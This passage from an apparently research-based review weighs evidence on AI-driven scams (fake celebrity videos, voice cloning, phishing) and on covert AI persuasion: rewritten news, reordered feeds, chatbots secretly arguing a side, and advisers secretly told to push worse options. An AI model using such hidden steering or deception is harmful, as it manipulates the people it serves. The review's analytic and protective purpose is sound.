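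Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the $893 million. The Senate committee describes one victim who lost more than $690,000 after watching a fake video of Elon Musk. Cloning relatives' voices appears to account for very little, as ScamWatchHQ's *FBI IC3 2025 Internet Crime Report* puts losses from voice cloning in distress scams at just over $5 million. If that is right, people have so far lost far more to AI through fake celebrities and investments than through the fake family emergencies Palisade warned about.

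The AI figures depend on victims mentioning AI in their complaints. Someone who never suspects a fake won't mention it, so the most convincing fakes are the most likely to go uncounted. Other victims may blame AI for a voice that was a good human impression. AARP, the organization for older Americans, cites a Microsoft analysis of 531,000 fraud reports that has the same problem. In that analysis, scams that victims identified as involving AI rose 20-fold from 2023 to 2025, but publicity about AI scams may explain some of the rise.

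The FBI's general figures show no uniform surge:

| FBI category | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing, complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Government impersonation, complaints | 14,190 | 17,367 | 32,424 |
| Government impersonation, losses | $394 million | $406 million | $798 million |
| Business email compromise, losses | $2.95 billion | $2.77 billion | $3.05 billion |
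| Investment fraud, losses | $4.57 billion | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion |

Complaints about phishing fell by more than a third while the models that write it improved. People may ignore most phishing without reporting it, and a successful message may be counted in another category. Still, anyone who expected a surge in reports after 2023 has to explain the fall. Losses to business email compromise, in which scammers pose as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, barely changed. Government impersonation nearly doubled in 2025. Cheaper automated calls could have contributed, but the totals don't show how much.

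The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects its own fraud reports, which overlap with the FBI's. It told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that Americans reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2025, including more than $3.5 billion to impostors. Reported impostor losses have nearly tripled since 2020, the FTC says, but that period began well before cheap voice cloning was available.

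In its 2026 report, the Senate Aging Committee calls AI-generated scams that target older people far more convincing than traditional ones. As evidence on phishing, it cites the 54% click rate from the late-2024 experiment but doesn't mention that the rate came from about 25 people, mostly from universities.

### Checking who is calling

Palisade's two steps, noticing when the stakes are high and then verifying the caller through another channel, also apply to calls from strangers. If a bank calls, people should hang up and ring the number on its public website, because the number on the screen doesn't prove who is calling, as NCC's tests showed. A scammer controls the incoming call but usually not the number the customer looks up.

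Listening carefully is a much weaker defence. In Heiding's voice study, people identified AI voices as AI 70% of the time, but recognized human voices as human only 24% to 46% of the time. They had become suspicious of everybody, so a family that relies on listening will hang up on real relatives as well as fake ones. Regular users of AI did no better than people who never used it.

A code word agreed in advance is safer than Palisade's fallback of asking about shared history, because a scammer who has researched the family may know some of the answers. The FBI recommends a code word, according to the Senate committee, and participants in the 14-person study came up with the same idea. It works only if a frightened grandparent remembers to ask for it.

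Noticing the danger may be the harder step. In 2025 FBI agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being scammed. Scammers can build trust over months in these schemes, so victims may never see a sudden, suspicious request. The ViKing experiment suggests that warnings help, but a third of the participants who received the strongest warning still gave away the information.

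Even after a person has been fooled, the FBI can ask banks to freeze the money if the victim reports the transfer quickly. In 2025 it froze $679 million, or 58%, of the $1.16 billion at stake in the cases where it tried this. Software can also stop some scams before anyone reads them. In the late-2024 email study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 genuine ones. But 18 emails are too few to show that a filter would block less than one real message in fifty, a rate that would soon annoy users.

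### Ladish's two predictions

In April 2024 Ladish suggested that well-prompted models were about as good as a decent human at writing one-shot phishing emails. This now looks right for generic messages, where Czybik's team found almost no difference between human and AI writing. For tailored messages the evidence is mixed. Heiding's team found that AI emails did as well as an expert-written email, but that email was written for a whole group. When an expert researched each target, the expert's emails easily beat the AI's, though the models tested were weaker than the best available. An earlier experiment with GPT-4, which Czybik's team also discusses, found click rates of up to 44% for the model's emails and up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. On this evidence, models match decent human writers, as Ladish claimed, but do not match very good ones.

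Ladish's prediction that real-time deception by voice would be possible by about April 2025 has come true. ViKing ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which was already available when he spoke, so the technology may have been closer than he realized. The clearest evidence that criminals were using it by then is an account from Vijay Balasubramaniyan, whose company Pindrop sells protection against voice fraud. He told AARP that his team had been listening in on a West African scam call centre for years when, in 2024, AI-generated voices replaced 12 of its employees. Without that account, the strongest evidence of deception outside a role-play is NCC's, published in September 2025, and in that case a human did the talking. Palisade has not reported making such a call.

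## Whether covertly altered content changes opinions

Palisade Research built FoxVox, the extension that rewrites web pages to suit a slant, to warn that AI could be used to manipulate people's opinions. The warning combines three claims: AI can rewrite pages convincingly, someone with access to readers would secretly use this on them, and the readers' opinions would change. FoxVox is evidence only for the first. Other researchers have since tested the third, using news articles, social media feeds and chatbots. Hidden slant has mostly changed political opinions very little, while an AI that openly argues its case can change them a lot.

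### Rewritten news

For *News Customization with AI* (2025), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues built a phone app that does much the same job as FoxVox. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to turn Associated Press articles into several versions, including a neutral summary, a liberal version and a conservative one. In a story about Republican unease over government cuts, the conservative version called the lawmakers' unease "thoughtful concerns", while the liberal headline described the criticism as bipartisan. The researchers told the models not to invent or leave out facts. An automated check found that the neutral summary supported about 96% of the main facts in the political versions.

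People who compared a political version with the neutral one could tell which was more liberal or conservative about 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The slant was mild enough that many people missed it even when asked to look for it.

To measure the effect on readers, the researchers gave each of about 2,000 people one unlabeled version of every article. These people didn't know that other versions existed. The liberal version went to 237 of them and the conservative version to 254. For ten days they could earn $1 for each day they read at least three articles, and users of the app averaged about four minutes a day. Whichever version they received, they ended up no more or less polarized than people who could choose their own. The researchers measured both feelings about the other party and positions on five issues, including immigration and gun control.

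This is the closest anyone has come to testing FoxVox on readers, and it counts against the warning. But polarization is an imperfect measure of persuasion. If the liberal version had nudged all readers to the left, Democrats would have moved away from the centre and Republicans towards it, and the two shifts could have cancelled out.

The app also kept the facts intact, but a dishonest publisher could change them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI. Models allowed to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theory. The study tested conversations rather than articles, but it suggests that a page with invented evidence could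 change opinions more than a page with slanted adjectives.

### Flattering readers' biases

Palisade also warned that websites could covertly slant content toward their readers' biases. Chopra's team let other users of the app choose the slant of their news. Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal version and Republicans 25% on the conservative one, but the neutral default was more popular with both. When the researchers replaced the political options with one called "Facts Only", users spent 46% of their time on it. So there is some demand for news that matches readers' politics, but more for news with less opinion.

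People may still put up with a slant they would not have chosen. Users who could choose a version almost never picked the one that made the news more negative. But after the payments stopped, people who were given that version without knowing about the others kept reading it about as much as people given the neutral version read theirs. A publisher might therefore lose few readers by changing the tone of its articles.

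Whether flattery hardens people's views is less clear. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's positions on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI could make people less confident for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident.

### Reordered feeds

A platform can also influence readers by choosing which posts they see first, without changing the text. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, a study that *Science* published the following year. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. It then moved those posts down the feed for some participants and added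 more of them for others.

The study followed 1,256 Democrats and Republicans for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension did not change their feeds for the first three days. Afterwards, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party about 2 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than a comparison group did, and people who had seen more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues liken each shift to at least three years of change in American partisan feeling. The true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large as these estimates. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so the study did not measure how long the change lasted.

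This experiment is better evidence than FoxVox that someone could influence readers without their noticing. The participants had agreed to install the extension, but 74% said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, and the rest guessed at changes the researchers had not made. They also didn't use the site significantly more or less, so a platform could probably do the same without driving people away. Reordering would also be hard to catch, because a reordered feed contains only genuine posts and everyone's feed is different anyway. A rewritten headline is easier to expose, since two readers can compare screens.

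People can feel colder towards the other party without changing their minds about a policy, though. Piccardi and colleagues also point to large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no effect on polarization from showing posts in chronological order.

### Hidden arguments in a chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a longer test of covert persuasion, in which people don't realize that something is trying to change their views. The 3,160 participants each received a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

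Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. That is equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Economic policy may rarely come up when people ask a chatbot for recipes or help with a spreadsheet. The effect may therefore be small because people saw few hidden arguments, not because such arguments are weak. But anyone who tampered with a real chatbot would have the same problem, since steering every conversation towards taxes would soon reveal the tampering.

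Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Going by their figures, however, if fewer than about one user in twenty would agree to such a conversation, the hidden arguments would change more minds overall, because they reach everyone who uses the chatbot.

A chatbot that merely leans to one side may have even less effect than one that argues covertly. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a large effect on people's positions when a model was told to argue for a side, but no detectable effect from the model's natural lean.

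Hidden steering has worked much better on people who ask for advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 participants. Participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were secretly instructed to promote a worse option, and they shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 points in emotional ones. Most participants still called these advisers helpful.

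The experiment is a stronger reason to worry about shopping assistants with hidden objectives than about slanted newspapers. People comparing unfamiliar fitness trackers have no settled opinion and want a recommendation, whereas people reading about taxes often have an opinion already and have not asked for advice.

### Open persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared leading AI models with skilled people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy, discussed it with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in agreement, in percentage points, compared with people who had a non-political chat.

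| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found, in experiments with 19,145 people, that leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements.

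A persuader doesn't seem to gain much by hiding that a message comes from an AI. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans. Messages about public policy were just as persuasive when labelled as written by an AI as when labelled as written by a human expert, even though most participants believed the labels. Labelling AI-written news would therefore not necessarily protect readers from it.

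### Why a conversation may work better than altered text

Hackenburg's team found strong evidence that the AI's advantage over humans came from supplying more information, faster. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

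*Just the Facts* (2026) tested what makes AI conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The conversations were much less effective when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Roughly halving the number of words did not detectably weaken them, so length alone probably doesn't explain their effect. A slanted rewrite that calls the estate tax a "death tax" adds no evidence and answers no objections. That may be why the news app had so little effect, although neither team compared a conversation with a secretly rewritten article.

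Researchers disagree about whether conversation itself makes AI more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, and GPT-4.5 52% more. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring was much more persuasive than one generic message. Even a 52% increase could not explain a difference as large as 21 points to 1.

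People may also resist an AI less than they resist another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated an AI on questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed the AI was human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded, apparently because they saw little point in trying to change its mind. This helps explain why an AI might persuade people better than a person would, but not why it would persuade them better than a newspaper, since readers can't argue with a newspaper either.

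Attention is a plausible explanation, but these experiments have not isolated it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Participants in a persuasion experiment have to read the AI's arguments and reply to them. Users of the news app could skim, and their four minutes a day covered sport and lifestyle as well as politics. Tadepalli similarly argues that AIs can win a debate but "can't make you listen". Altered pages avoid part of this problem because readers have chosen to open them, but they may still skip the altered sentence.

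### Influence campaigns

Real influence campaigns offer some evidence about whether people with a motive would secretly deceive readers. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that had used ChatGPT.

The Iranian operators invented seven authors and used AI to write pitches and polish articles for small news outlets. They published almost 100 articles this way, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Middle East Monitor alone ran at least 21, under four of the invented names. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to produce such convincing writing a few years earlier. The operators also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these appeared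 to draw little attention, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. Their widest-reaching effort used an older kind of deception; they said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. After a Polish news report about one such event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering Poland.

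These campaigns leave little doubt that some people will secretly use AI to mislead readers. But the operators added articles, comments and fake documents rather than altering pages that readers already trusted. The Polish politician's response shows that the story spread, but not that it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI can report only on campaigns it detects, so better-hidden ones may have had more effect.

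### Small shifts and long exposure

People who share Ladish's worry can reply that a shift of 1 percentage point matters in a large audience. Among ten million readers it amounts to 100,000 people, and close elections have been decided by fewer votes. But the effect on an election also depends on how many voters see the altered content. If a tenth of voters used an altered site, a 1-point shift among them would move the overall vote by a tenth of a point.

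The experiments were also short, and the result of longer exposure depends on how quickly its effects fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If the effects of hidden arguments kept fading at that rate every month, continuing the chatbot experiment for years would increase its eight-week effect by only about a fifth, because old gains would disappear nearly as fast as new ones arrived. If nothing faded, five years would produce a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations, three times the effect of the open conversation. Both calculations rest on guesses about what happens after the experiment's eight weeks.

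Participants in experiments that alter one app, feed or chatbot can still read other news and talk to other people, so these experiments cannot rule out a larger effect from a platform that controlled most of what someone read. Such a platform could repeat the same slant across many subjects and remove the reports that contradicted it. A disguised browser extension could come close to this on one computer by altering every newspaper its user opened, so comparing them would no longer expose the change. Researchers could hardly get permission to impose this kind of control on unsuspecting people for years, so the best evidence may have to come from the platforms' own records.
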